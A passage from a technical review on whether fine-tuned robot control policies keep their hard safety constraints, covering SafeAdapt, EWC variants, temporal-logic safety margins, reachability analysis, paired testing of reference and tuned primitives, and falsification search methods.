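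EWC became less effective when the agent had more to learn before it reached the familiar stages. Wołczyk and colleagues scored transfer on a scale where 0 means no benefit over training from scratch and 1 is the maximum. For the bolt-removal skill, EWC scored 0.77 with one unfamiliar stage before it and 0.46 with four. Cloning stayed between 0.92 and 0.95. Even a buffer of 100 samples preserved much of the skill, although performance dropped further at first.

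All these results concern capability, since the researchers measured scores and success rates on tasks that had no safety constraints. A policy that can no longer push an object around a wall is obviously faulty, but a primitive may keep nearly all its skill and still break a hard constraint in a few states.

### Safe trajectories with unsafe choices

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to act safely in small grid worlds, fine-tuned them on a second layout, and then tested whether they still acted safely in the first. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid to reach a goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples on a 5-by-5 grid and must avoid poisoned ones.

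A labelling function marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one available action there is unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues used two measures of safety. The critical-state safety rate is the share of safety-critical states in which the policy's most probable action is safe:

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{sc}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S_{\mathrm{sc}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\mathrm{sc}}} \phi(s)$$

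Here S_sc is the set of safety-critical states, and φ(s) is 1 if the most probable action in *s* is safe and 0 otherwise. The trajectory safety rate is the share of episodes in which the agent takes no unsafe action. The table gives averages over ten training runs, all measured on the original layout:

| Environment | Policy | Safe critical states | Safe trajectories | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
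| Frozen Lake | Before tuning | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| | Tuned, no anchor | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| | Tuned with EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| | Tuned with SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Poisoned Apple | Before tuning | 100% | 100% | 1.96 |
| | Tuned, no anchor | 93% | 100% | 0.91 |
| | Tuned with EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 |
| | Tuned with SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 |

In Poisoned Apple, every trajectory of the EWC policies was safe, but the policies chose an unsafe action in 7% of the safety-critical states. The critical-state rate counts all these states equally, even those the agent never enters, while the trajectory rate depends only on the states along the agent's path. All the unsafe choices were in states off that path, so running episodes alone would not have revealed them. On both measures, EWC was no safer than tuning without an anchor.

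In Frozen Lake, the trajectory rate was the lower of the two rates because some of the errors lay on the agent's path, and a single error there makes an episode unsafe. The spread between training runs suggests that there were very few errors. All ten unanchored policies scored 88%, which fits one unsafe choice among eight critical states. EWC averaged 94% with a standard deviation of 6 points, which fits five runs with one such error and five with none. The standard deviation of EWC's trajectory rate was 49 points, which would fit an agent that always crossed safely in six runs and never did in the other four.

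On a different series of Frozen Lake maps, as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 squares, the critical-state rate of the EWC policies rose from 67% to 79%, but their trajectory rate fell from 30% to 12%. Longer paths probably account for much of the drop. If a policy chose safely in 79% of critical states and its errors were independent, a path through nine of them would be safe only 12% of the time.

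The braking primitive resembles the Poisoned Apple policies because its unsafe choices lie in states that its planner avoids. The critical-state rate would reveal this fault, but it doesn't measure risk, since an error in a state the robot could never reach lowers the rate as much as an error in a state it passes through.

Anisimov and colleagues point to the form of the penalty as the reason EWC failed here, since a strong enough reward can outweigh it. Too little data is probably not the main reason, because they allowed up to 1,000 states from the original training for computing the Fisher information, and the small Frozen Lake grid has only 16 squares.

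### A box of safe weights

SafeAdapt replaces the penalty with a limit that training cannot exceed. Before tuning, the algorithm computes a range for every weight around its original value:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref},i} - \alpha_i \le \theta_i \le \theta_{\mathrm{ref},i} + \alpha_i$$

Together these ranges form a box, and the algorithm proves that every policy inside it chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. The policy therefore stays safe on the original task throughout training without needing to be retested after each change.

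The proof uses interval bound propagation. The algorithm passes ranges of values from layer to layer, instead of calculating the network's output for one set of weights. The resulting range for each output is guaranteed to contain every value that the weights in the box could produce. An optimizer then makes the box as large as it can while the safety condition still holds.

That condition requires the *m* safe actions in a state to have a combined probability above m/(1+m). The most probable safe action then has a probability above 1/(1+m), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the policy's top choice must be safe. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. The algorithm applies the condition to the worst safety-critical state, whereas the anchors average over states.

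The agents could still learn their new tasks. On the small Frozen Lake grid, all the tuned policies reached the new goal in every run. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt scored 0.96 on the new layout, compared with 0.86 for EWC. On the 8-by-8 lake, SafeAdapt succeeded 88% of the time and EWC 100%. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that is good at the new task, or even one that still reaches the old task's goal.

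The method does not work unchanged on a robot primitive. It needs a finite list of states, but a robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so a proof would have to cover whole regions of states. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. A primitive that samples its actions could still pick an unsafe one, because unsafe actions keep some probability under the condition. The original policy must be safe in every listed state, so Anisimov and colleagues gave theirs extra safety training. In larger networks, interval bounds become looser and the box may shrink.

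The labelling function also checks only one step ahead, which is enough on a grid, where the agent has no momentum. But a robot moving at 2 m/s with an obstacle 1.1 m ahead will not hit it within the next tenth of a second, however badly it brakes, so a one-step label would miss the mistake that makes the collision unavoidable. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving labels from a shield, a component that overrides unsafe actions, to cover rules that span several steps.

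### An anchored robot arm that hit its joint limits

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy with an EWC penalty after it had been trained under a safety limit. In simulation, the policy learned to move a robot arm to one of four targets without turning its joints too far. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a real arm and in a more realistic simulator, one target at a time, with ten updates of ten episodes each.

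When tuned for reward alone, the arm sped up, overshot the target and hit its joint limits, with or without the EWC penalty, and further training did not correct this. The arm became safer only when the objective included the safety cost, which brought average cost within a limit ten times stricter than the original. Adding the EWC penalty to that objective also helped the policy remain good at the targets it was not practising.

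These violations occurred at the target the arm was practising, so they were not rare-state failures. The untuned policy was also an imperfect reference for the anchor, because it sometimes reached the joint limits itself. In a separate grasping task, the combined method reduced average cost to zero and raised the real robot's success rate from 20% to 60%. But that test used five training runs and tuned the policy for one object position, so it provides little evidence about rare collisions.

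### Forgetting and safety costs

Continual learning trains an agent on a series of tasks and tries to preserve what it learned on earlier ones. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) studied it with two simulated robots, a "cheetah" and an "ant", which earned rewards for running far and penalties for exceeding a speed limit. After every million training steps, the researchers removed or restored legs, so the robots had to learn new ways to move and later faced conditions they had met before.

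On the intact cheetah, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost at each update, had a total cost of 787 for breaking the speed limit. It lost an average of 46.6% of its reward between leaving a task and returning to it. EWC combined with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, lost only 26.1%, but it largely ignored the speed limit, with a total cost of 25,044.

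The researchers' remedy, Safe EWC, keeps the EWC penalty and subtracts the cost from the reward:

$$r_{\text{Safe EWC}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\,C(s,a)$$

Setting β to 5 made the highest cost about as important as the highest reward. The policy then learns to respect the limit on each task, and EWC protects the weights that support this safer behaviour. On the intact cheetah, Safe EWC lost 19.6% of its reward and had a cost of 680, both better than CPO's results.

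*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more algorithms and added a robot arm, which had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way. Forgetting here is how much performance the agent had lost when it returned to a task, as a share of what it had gained on that task. Performance means reward for the cheetah and ant, and success rate for the arm. A negative value means the agent did better on its return.

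| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.242 | 577 | 0.013 | 801 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 | 0.070 | 25,014 |

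CPO is the clearest example of the trade-off between safety and memory. CPPO-PID, which automatically adjusts a penalty on cost, had low costs on the cheetah and ant and forgot no more than plain PPO. Its results on the arm are not very informative because it completed the tasks only 1% of the time. Safe EWC succeeded 14% of the time on the arm, compared with 85% for CPO, so some of its safety came from failing to do the task. Costs on the arm also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often larger than the averages.

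Nothing in the training of the PPO agent with EWC had discouraged speeding, so EWC was preserving the weights of a policy that ignored the speed limit. The agent's high costs therefore do not show that EWC lost a safe behaviour. The robot-arm experiment by Josifovski and colleagues is better evidence of whether anchoring preserves safe behaviour, because their policy had trained under a safety limit before they anchored it.

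Coursey and colleagues tried two other ways to combine EWC with safety. One was meant to make unsafe behaviour easier to forget by reducing the protection of weights associated with it. It divided each sample's contribution to the Fisher information by one plus the sample's cost. Costs remained close to those of ordinary EWC, at 6,294 for the cheetah and 11,209 for the ant, because the reward still encouraged unsafe behaviour.

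The other variant added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The cheetah's cost rose from 393 to 6,423, which Coursey and colleagues attribute to the cost term being too weak. But the reward, forgetting and cost all match those of ordinary EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the term had no effect. A recorded cost does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

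Changing the task could bring back unsafe behaviour even though the rule stayed the same. CPO's costs jumped when the arm moved from the faucet task to the button task, and again when the button task was repeated later. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but had a low success rate. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, likewise concludes that preserving task performance does not necessarily preserve safety.

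Both comparisons treat safety as a soft constraint, and every method in the table had costs above zero. Total cost over training is also a poor measure of safety in rarely visited states, because frequent small violations can outweigh a rare serious one.

### The missing test on two-level agents

No published experiment appears to have jointly fine-tuned a planner and its low-level skills with regularization, then tested whether a hard constraint still holds in rarely visited states. The evidence that such agents develop hidden violations is therefore indirect.

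Some studies come close to this test. Hao and colleagues tuned both levels of Skill-Critic with a KL anchor, but they aimed for better performance and set no hard constraint. Gorbov and colleagues trained both levels for safety, but judged the result against a cost budget. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) requires each skill to satisfy its safety constraints for as long as it runs, and enforces them with control barrier functions, which restrict actions to keep the system within a safe set. The paper aims to learn safe skills under a planner rather than test whether existing skills stay safe under an anchor.

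The nearest evidence comes from the Poisoned Apple grid-world policies, which made unsafe choices in states that they avoided during their own episodes. In a two-level agent, a new planner could bring a primitive into such states. But we can't infer from grid-world results how often this happens in robots, whose states and actions are continuous. Researchers could measure this by freezing a tuned primitive, starting it in states that its planner avoids, and comparing its violations with those of the reference primitive.

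## Defining a violation and the states to be tested

Before comparing the two primitives this way, engineers have to write the hard constraint in a form that a computer can check on a recorded run. They also have to choose which starting states, commands and disturbances to test.

### From a rule to a margin

Engineers often write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an extension of an older logic to real-valued signals such as distances and speeds. A rule combines simple comparisons with words such as "and", "always" and "eventually", and the last two can have a time limit.

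Such a rule gives each run a verdict of true or false and also a margin, a number that is negative if the run broke the rule. Much of the literature calls this number robustness. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the standard way to calculate it:

| Rule | Margin |
|---|---|
| *x* is at least *c* | *x* − *c* |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
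| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| Always A | The smallest margin of A at any time |
| Eventually A | The largest margin of A at any time |

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains that "always" takes a minimum because it works like a series of "ands", one for each time step.

For the braking robot, the rule is that the distance *x* to the obstacle must always be at least 0, so the margin is the smallest distance reached. Starting at 2 m/s from 1.1 m away, the reference primitive has a margin of 0.10 m. The tuned primitive needs 1.146 m to stop, so its margin is −0.046 m. The simulator must let the robot pass through the obstacle to record a negative margin. If it halts the robot on contact, every collision gets a margin of 0, whether it is a light touch or a crash at full speed.

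A second rule requires the robot to slow to 0.1 m/s within one second. After one second the reference primitive has stopped, which gives a margin of 0.1 m/s. The tuned primitive is still moving at 0.167 m/s, so its margin is −0.067 m/s. Without the time limit, no finite recording could prove a violation, because the robot might still slow down later.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) gives an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. At each moment, the margin is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically, the margin is the larger of −50 and −20, which is −20, so 20 more feet of vertical separation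 would have prevented the violation.

A margin helps a search because it ranks the runs that passed. A run that stopped 2 cm from the obstacle is a better starting point for finding a collision than one that stopped 2 m away, though both would get the same true-or-false verdict. Corso and colleagues note that random testing without this kind of guidance can become impractically slow when failures are rare.

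Margins can mislead when a rule combines different units. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car on a race track whose margin is the minimum of four terms: its distances from the track boundary in metres, from an upper and a lower speed limit in metres per second, and from a turning limit in radians per second. A margin of 0.05 could mean that the car is 5 cm from the edge or 0.05 m/s below its upper speed limit. Dividing each term by its normal range makes the terms comparable, but Corso and colleagues point out that engineers may not know the range in advance.

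The recording also has to be complete. At ten samples a second, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm between samples and could clip a corner without any sample showing it. Checking only the final state would miss even more, such as a collision after which the robot backs away.

### The operating set

The operating set contains the starting states *S*, the command sequences *Z* and the disturbance sequences *W* for which the constraint must hold. With ρ as the margin of the resulting run, the requirement is

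$$\rho(s,z,w) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in S,\; z \in Z,\; w \in W$$

One negative margin is enough to show that the primitive fails the requirement. Disturbances include pushes, slopes, slippery floors and sensor errors. If the primitive picks its actions at random, its random draws belong in *W* too. For example, a primitive that draws its braking force from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, cannot meet the requirement for all draws. The engineer can limit the draws or always use the average action, provided the deployed robot does the same.

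The set *Z* must contain every command the interface accepts, not only those the current planner tends to send, since the planner may change. For the humanoid of Sleiman and colleagues, that means every combination of values within the twelve clipped ranges. If this is too much to test, an engineer can narrow the interface to reject the untested combinations. *Z* must also include command changes partway through a skill, such as a stop order that the planner cancels and then repeats.

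Some commands conflict with the constraint. If the planner commands 2 m/s when the robot is 10 cm from a wall, the primitive must reject the command, the interface must block it, or the rule must make the planner responsible for not issuing it. Slides from Toyota Research Institute of North America describe the same problem for cars that face an adversarial road user, where "never crash" is insufficient as a requirement until someone specifies the exceptions.

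Writing the exceptions into the formula can distort the margin. Ferrere, Nickovic and colleagues (2019) observe that signal temporal logic does not distinguish a system's inputs from its outputs. Suppose the rule is "if the commanded speed stays below 2 m/s, the robot never hits anything". This is equivalent to "the command exceeds the limit, or the robot never hits anything", so its margin is the larger of the two conditions' margins. If a command of 1.99 m/s leads to a 50 cm overshoot, those margins are −0.01 and −0.5, so the rule's margin is −0.01 and a serious collision looks like a slight violation. It is safer to restrict the commands beforehand and calculate the margin from the robot's motion alone.

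### States that no controller could save

A robot moving at 2 m/s with an obstacle 10 cm ahead will hit it whatever the primitive does. If the test included such states, every primitive would fail. A search for low margins would also be steered toward such states and away from the fault that fine-tuning introduced, because the reference primitive's margin is −0.9 m in this example, while the fault's margin is only −0.046 m.

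The starting states should therefore be recoverable, meaning that at least one possible controller can still avoid a violation. If the brakes can deliver at most 2 m/s², the shortest stopping distance is v²/(2 × 2), so a state is recoverable when

$$x \ge \frac{v^2}{4}$$

At 2 m/s the limit is 1.0 m, so the state at 1.1 m belongs in the test, and a collision from that state is attributed to the tuned primitive.

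The same formula shows where the tuned primitive's faults lie. Above 1.5 m/s, its stopping distance exceeds the shortest possible one by v²/12 − 3/16 metres. This excess grows from zero at 1.5 m/s to 2.6 cm at 1.6 m/s and 14.6 cm at 2 m/s, so the faulty states form a thin wedge next to the boundary of the recoverable set. For an operating set with speeds up to 2 m/s and distances up to 5 m, the wedge makes up about 0.37% of the recoverable area. A tester who picked recoverable states uniformly at random would land in it about once in 270 tries.

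### Computing recoverable states

Most robots have no such simple formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method that computes, for each state, the best margin that any controller could achieve from there. Wang and colleagues give the equation for a robot that moves in discrete time steps. With disturbances included, it becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a}\min_{w} V\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}$$

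Here ℓ(s) is the margin in the current state alone, such as the distance to the obstacle, and *f* gives the next state after action *a* and disturbance *w*. A state *s* is recoverable if V(s) is at least 0.

A computer solves the equation on a grid of states. It first sets V(s) to ℓ(s) everywhere, then repeatedly recalculates each value from those of the possible next states until the values stop changing. Each round accounts for one more time step. At 2 m/s and 0.9 m from the obstacle, V starts at 0.9, so the state appears safe. With steps of 0.1 seconds and no disturbances, V falls to −0.1 after ten rounds, because even full braking would overshoot by 10 cm.

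*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between a controller that acts to avoid a violation and a disturbance that acts to cause one. The disturbance can respond instantly to the controller's choice. In the paper's aviation example, one aircraft is the controller and the other is the disturbance. The calculation finds every state from which the two could come within five miles of each other no matter how the first is flown.

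The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 101 grid points per quantity, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts 10,201 points for two quantities and more than a trillion for six, which would need several terabytes of memory. A robot arm with seven joints has at least fourteen quantities, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need about 10²⁸ points. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six quantities. Their race car has five, and they needed about 159 million points even with a coarse grid for two of them. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a calculation that took over 115 hours on a reduced grid for a small test vehicle modeled with six quantities.

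Grids also introduce errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that some standard algorithms can label unsafe states as safe at any finite resolution. A tester who relied on such a label would blame the primitive for an unavoidable collision. Mislabeling is most likely near the boundary, where the braking robot's faults also occur.

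Simulating a known backup controller takes less computation. Wang and colleagues describe methods that count a state as safe if the backup brings the system to a known safe condition, such as standing still, without breaking the constraint on the way. This can prove that a state is recoverable but not that it is unrecoverable, since a better controller might succeed where the backup fails. The reference primitive is an obvious backup for a tuned primitive.

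### Running both primitives from the same state

In a paired test, the engineer runs the reference and the tuned primitive from the same state, with the same commands and disturbances. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Tuned primitive safe | Tuned primitive violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference safe** | Both safe | New fault |
| **Reference violates** | Fault removed | Old fault, or an unrecoverable state |

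The state at 2 m/s and 1.1 m is a new fault. At 1.2 m both primitives are safe, but the margin falls from 0.20 m to 0.054 m, so comparing margins can reveal a change before it causes a violation.

This comparison can build on *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, in which Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) reset the simulator's random seed before each run so that chance events repeat. They define a "seed-bug" as a run in which the tested policy fails although another policy would succeed with the same seed. A planner's commands change as soon as the two robots move differently, so to compare the primitives alone, the engineer has to replay one fixed sequence of commands to both robots.

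Eniser and colleagues caution that a seed-bug is not always a real mistake. Suppose a person may step left or right, and the robot has to swerve before it can see which. If the seed sends the person left, a policy that swerves left fails and one that swerves right succeeds, though neither decision was better. The failed run still violates the hard constraint, but the successful run doesn't prove that the state was recoverable, because no controller could have handled both cases.

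When both primitives violate the constraint, the comparison cannot distinguish a fault that predates fine-tuning from an unrecoverable state. *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, examines how to confirm that a policy is to blame for a failure. It considers whether optimistic estimates of what is achievable could help, but finds that in general the tester still has to find a policy that does better. Engineers can try other controllers from the same state. If none succeeds and a reachability calculation would take too much computation, the cause remains undetermined.

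Eniser and colleagues also developed a test that needs no reference policy. If a policy succeeds in one situation and fails in an easier one, such as the same road with less traffic, the failure must have been avoidable. They found thousands of these failures in policies for three simple games. *Gimitest* (2026) applied the test to a policy that balances a pole on a cart and found over 100 cases in which the policy failed from a smaller starting angle than one it had handled.

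This test would miss the fault in the braking primitive. The tuned primitive's stopping distance rises steadily with speed, so whenever it fails, it also fails in every harder case, where the speed is higher or the obstacle is closer. Its behaviour is consistent but worse than before, and comparing it with the reference primitive reveals the decline.

### Whether the worst cases are realistic

The operating set should omit physically impossible states, such as a speed beyond what the motors can produce, because a primitive should not fail the test over states that can never occur. The case for omitting states that the current planner avoids is weaker, because a different planner may lead to them.

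Disturbances are harder to limit, since almost any robot will fail if the push is strong enough. A reasonable compromise is to test commands the interface allows and states that are physically possible, but to set the limits on disturbances from field data, such as the slipperiest floor or strongest push in the robot's logs. However, logs miss rare events. A disturbance that affects one stop in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000 independent stops. Setting each limit separately also allows combinations that may never happen, such as the strongest push on the slipperiest floor. Corso and colleagues describe a different approach, which estimates how likely each disturbance is and steers the search towards the more plausible failures.

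Assuming extreme disturbances can make a test too lenient. Suppose the most slippery floor limits braking to 1.5 m/s². On that floor, any controller needs at least 1.333 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the test includes only states that are recoverable on that floor, it excludes every state at this speed with an obstacle closer than 1.333 m, and the tuned primitive passes in every remaining state. Yet on a dry floor, it would hit an obstacle at 1.1 m that the reference primitive avoids. The engineer should therefore determine which states are recoverable for each floor separately. The primitive doesn't have to identify the floor to pass this test, because full braking is the best response on all of them.

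Vehicle regulators have adopted a similar compromise. United Nations Regulation 157 (text reproduced by Lexploria), which covers automated lane keeping, forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) proposes a way to quantify that phrase. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, the regulation uses two models to decide which accidents the system should be able to avoid in three types of motorway event. The models have the same role as the reference primitive in a paired test. Both are a lower standard than recoverability, which depends on what the best possible controller could do.

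### Faulty rules and unreliable checkers

A primitive can pass every test and still be unsafe if the rule is incomplete. A robot that never moves satisfies the rule that it must never reach the obstacle, and so does one that stops in time but brakes so hard that its load falls off. Adding a limit on deceleration would protect the load but also change which states are recoverable. If the load can tolerate only 1.5 m/s², no acceptable controller can stop from 2 m/s within 1.1 m, and the tuned primitive's softer braking in that state is no longer a fault.

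*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines software that prevents collisions between two aircraft by giving them opposite instructions. Neither of the software's two test suites checked that the instructions were opposite, and when the researchers added this check, the deployed code failed it. The only existing check in that area took its expected answer from the system's own state, so the expected answer changed with the fault. A paired test has a similar weakness if engineers report only new faults, because the results then omit any fault that the tuned primitive shares with the reference.

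Even a correct rule can only detect violations that show up in what the checker records. *RoboBugBench* (2026), which tests automatic repairs to robot software, found some false repairs that hid a failure without fixing its cause. They differed from real repairs in an internal setting that the checker did not record. If a real and a false repair produce the same recorded behaviour, they can't be distinguished by running more tests or by replacing the pass-or-fail verdict with a margin.

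*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, also points out that the verdicts of formal rules are only as good as the estimates of the robot's state. A simulator provides exact positions, but a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors. If the estimate can be wrong by 5 cm, the braking robot's 4.6 cm overshoot could register as a safe stop. The engineer can allow for this by requiring a margin of at least 5 cm, though this will also reject some safe runs.

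Checkers also raise false alarms. Wan and colleagues cite a tool for attacking robot policies. Its check for entering an unsafe region was triggered in 2 of 50 runs without any attack. That is 4%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%. At 4%, a search over 10,000 safe runs would produce about 400 false alarms. A search also makes such errors more common, because it looks for inputs that produce a low margin, including those that do so only because of a flaw in the simulator or the checker.

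Engineers can catch false alarms by replaying each reported violation and measuring it a second way. Missed violations are harder to find because the checker produces no report to replay. Engineers can guard against them by giving the checker runs that are known to break the rule, such as the tuned primitive's stop from 2 m/s and 1.1 m, and confirming that it flags them.

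## Searching for states in which the constraint fails

Falsification is a search for one run that violates the requirement. A computer can do it in a loop:

1. Pick a start state and a sequence of commands and disturbances from the operating set.
2. Reset the simulator to that state and run the tuned primitive.
3. Compute the margin of the run.
4. If the margin is negative, report the violation and stop. Otherwise pick the next trial and repeat.

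Search methods differ in how they pick the next trial. Most treat the primitive and the simulator as a black box, using only each run's inputs and the resulting margin.

Commands can change at any moment, so the engineer must first describe a whole sequence of them with a limited set of numbers. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a car's throttle over 50 seconds with seven values and its brake with three, and interpolates between them, so each trial is a point in a ten-dimensional box. Robots can need far more dimensions. Each command to Sleiman and colleagues' humanoid has twelve numbers, so a run of ten commands has 120 dimensions.

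### Sampling at random

The simplest method draws every trial uniformly at random and ignores earlier margins. For the braking robot, take all recoverable states with speeds up to 2 m/s and distances up to 5 m. The tuned primitive fails in the thin wedge described earlier, which is v²/12 − 3/16 metres wide at speeds above 1.5 m/s. The area of the wedge and the whole recoverable area are

$$\int_{1.5}^{2}\left(\frac{v^2}{12}-\frac{3}{16}\right)dv \approx 0.0347 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^2\left(5-\frac{v^2}{4}\right)dv \approx 9.33$$

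Their ratio gives the share, 0.37%. A thousand resets therefore yield about four violations on average, with a 2.4% chance of yielding none.

The robot takes about half a second on average to stop from these states, so at ten steps per second the thousand tests take about 5,000 time steps. In ordinary driving, the robot enters the dangerous state once in 100,000 steps, so 5,000 steps would have only a 5% chance of reaching it. Resetting the simulator helps because it puts the robot directly into states that the planner avoids.

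Random sampling rarely finds violations that require many inputs to be extreme at once. If each of ten inputs had to lie in the top tenth of its range, only one draw in ten billion would find one.

### Following the margin downhill

The tuned primitive's margin is the distance to the obstacle minus its stopping distance, so it falls as the distance shrinks or the speed grows. Suppose a search starts at a speed of 1 m/s and a distance of 3 m, where the margin is 2.75 m, and takes small steps in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. The speed reaches its limit of 2 m/s when the distance is about 1.76 m. From there only the distance can change, and the margin turns negative when the distance falls below 1.146 m. A search that continues past the first violation ends at the corner of the recoverable set, v = 2 m/s and x = 1.0 m, where the margin reaches its minimum of −0.146 m.

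The search finds its first violation after about 23 steps of length 0.1, where a change of 1 metre counts the same as a change of 1 metre per second. Each step takes three simulations to measure the slope: one at the current point, one at a slightly different speed and one at a slightly different distance. The search therefore needs about 70 simulations, while random sampling needs about 270 on average.

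The search does not find the fault from every start. When it starts at 0.5 m/s and 1 m, the same procedure ends at about 0.77 m/s and 0.15 m, on the edge of the recoverable set. The margin is zero all along this edge up to 1.5 m/s, because in that range the tuned primitive brakes as hard as the robot can. The search therefore has no slope to follow toward the fault at higher speeds. About 35% of uniformly drawn starts end on this flat stretch. Restarting from new random states helps, because five independent starts all end there only about once in 200 attempts.

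### Other ways to pick the next trial

Simulated annealing avoids some dead ends by sometimes accepting a worse trial. It makes a random change to the current trial, and if the margin rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

$$e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

With β at 10 per metre, the search accepts a change that is 10 cm worse 37% of the time. With β at 100, it does so once in 22,000 times. The search usually raises β as it goes, so that it moves widely at first and settles later. On a flat stretch, Δ is zero and the search accepts every change, so it wanders but can still leave by chance. Random changes may also take a trial outside the operating set. Corso and colleagues describe hit-and-run sampling, which prevents this by picking a random direction, calculating how far it can go without breaking any limit, and choosing a point within that range.

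The cross-entropy method draws a batch of perhaps a hundred trials from a probability distribution, fits a new distribution to the ten with the lowest margins, and repeats. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab lists it among methods for estimating failure probabilities, but it can also be used to search for failures. For the braking robot, the worst tenth of recoverable states contains all the failing ones, so draws from a distribution that matched this tenth exactly would violate the constraint 3.7% of the time instead of 0.37%. But the worst tenth is a thin, curved strip along the edge of the recoverable set, and the usual normal distribution fits it only loosely. If there are two separate faults, the distribution may shrink around one and never produce the other.

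Bayesian optimization suits slow simulators because it uses the results of all earlier runs to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to those results. The model predicts the margin at each untried point and how uncertain that prediction is, and the search picks a point where the predicted margin is low or the uncertainty is high. Gaussian processes become impractical with many dimensions or many trials. Corso and colleagues report two partial remedies: fitting separate models to promising regions and searching a random lower-dimensional slice of the space.

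All these methods choose a whole run in advance, whereas tree search builds it piece by piece. A rapidly exploring random tree stores every state it has reached. It draws a random target state, starts from the nearest stored state, and tries inputs that move the robot towards the target. Once one branch has brought the robot to 2 m/s, many different runs can continue from there. But the simulator has to restore saved states or replay runs exactly, and long runs can require very large trees. If the robot can reach only a small part of the state space, it cannot reach most targets and the tree barely grows.

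Monte Carlo tree search needs less from the simulator because it starts every run from the beginning. It uses a reward to decide which branches to extend. According to the Stanford AI Lab overview, researchers used it to find failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system when they could control only the simulator's random seed.

When a simulation takes hours, an engineer can train a surrogate, a fast approximate model, on a few simulator runs, search it for violations, and replay each one in the simulator. If a violation disappears in the replay, the replay becomes new training data for the surrogate. The surrogate may be wrong in the states where the constraint fails, because the first runs rarely visit them.

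A differentiable simulator can calculate how a small change in each input would change the result, which gives the slope in every dimension at once. With 120 dimensions, measuring the slope by trial would take 121 simulations per step. The difficulty is that the margin of an "always" rule is a minimum over time, so its slope depends on a single moment and can jump when another moment becomes the worst. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, use a smooth substitute:

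$$\min(a_1,\dots,a_m) \approx -\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k a_i}$$

The substitute is always too low, by up to log(m)/k. If a robot stands still 0.1 m from an obstacle for 100 time steps, setting *k* to 2 gives a margin of −2.2 m, although the robot never touched anything. Setting *k* to 1,000 keeps the error below 5 mm, but the slope then changes almost as abruptly as before. Kötz and colleagues set *k* to 2 and computed the exact margin when they tested each candidate on the real system. Smoothing the minimum does not help when the robot's behavior changes abruptly, for example on contact.
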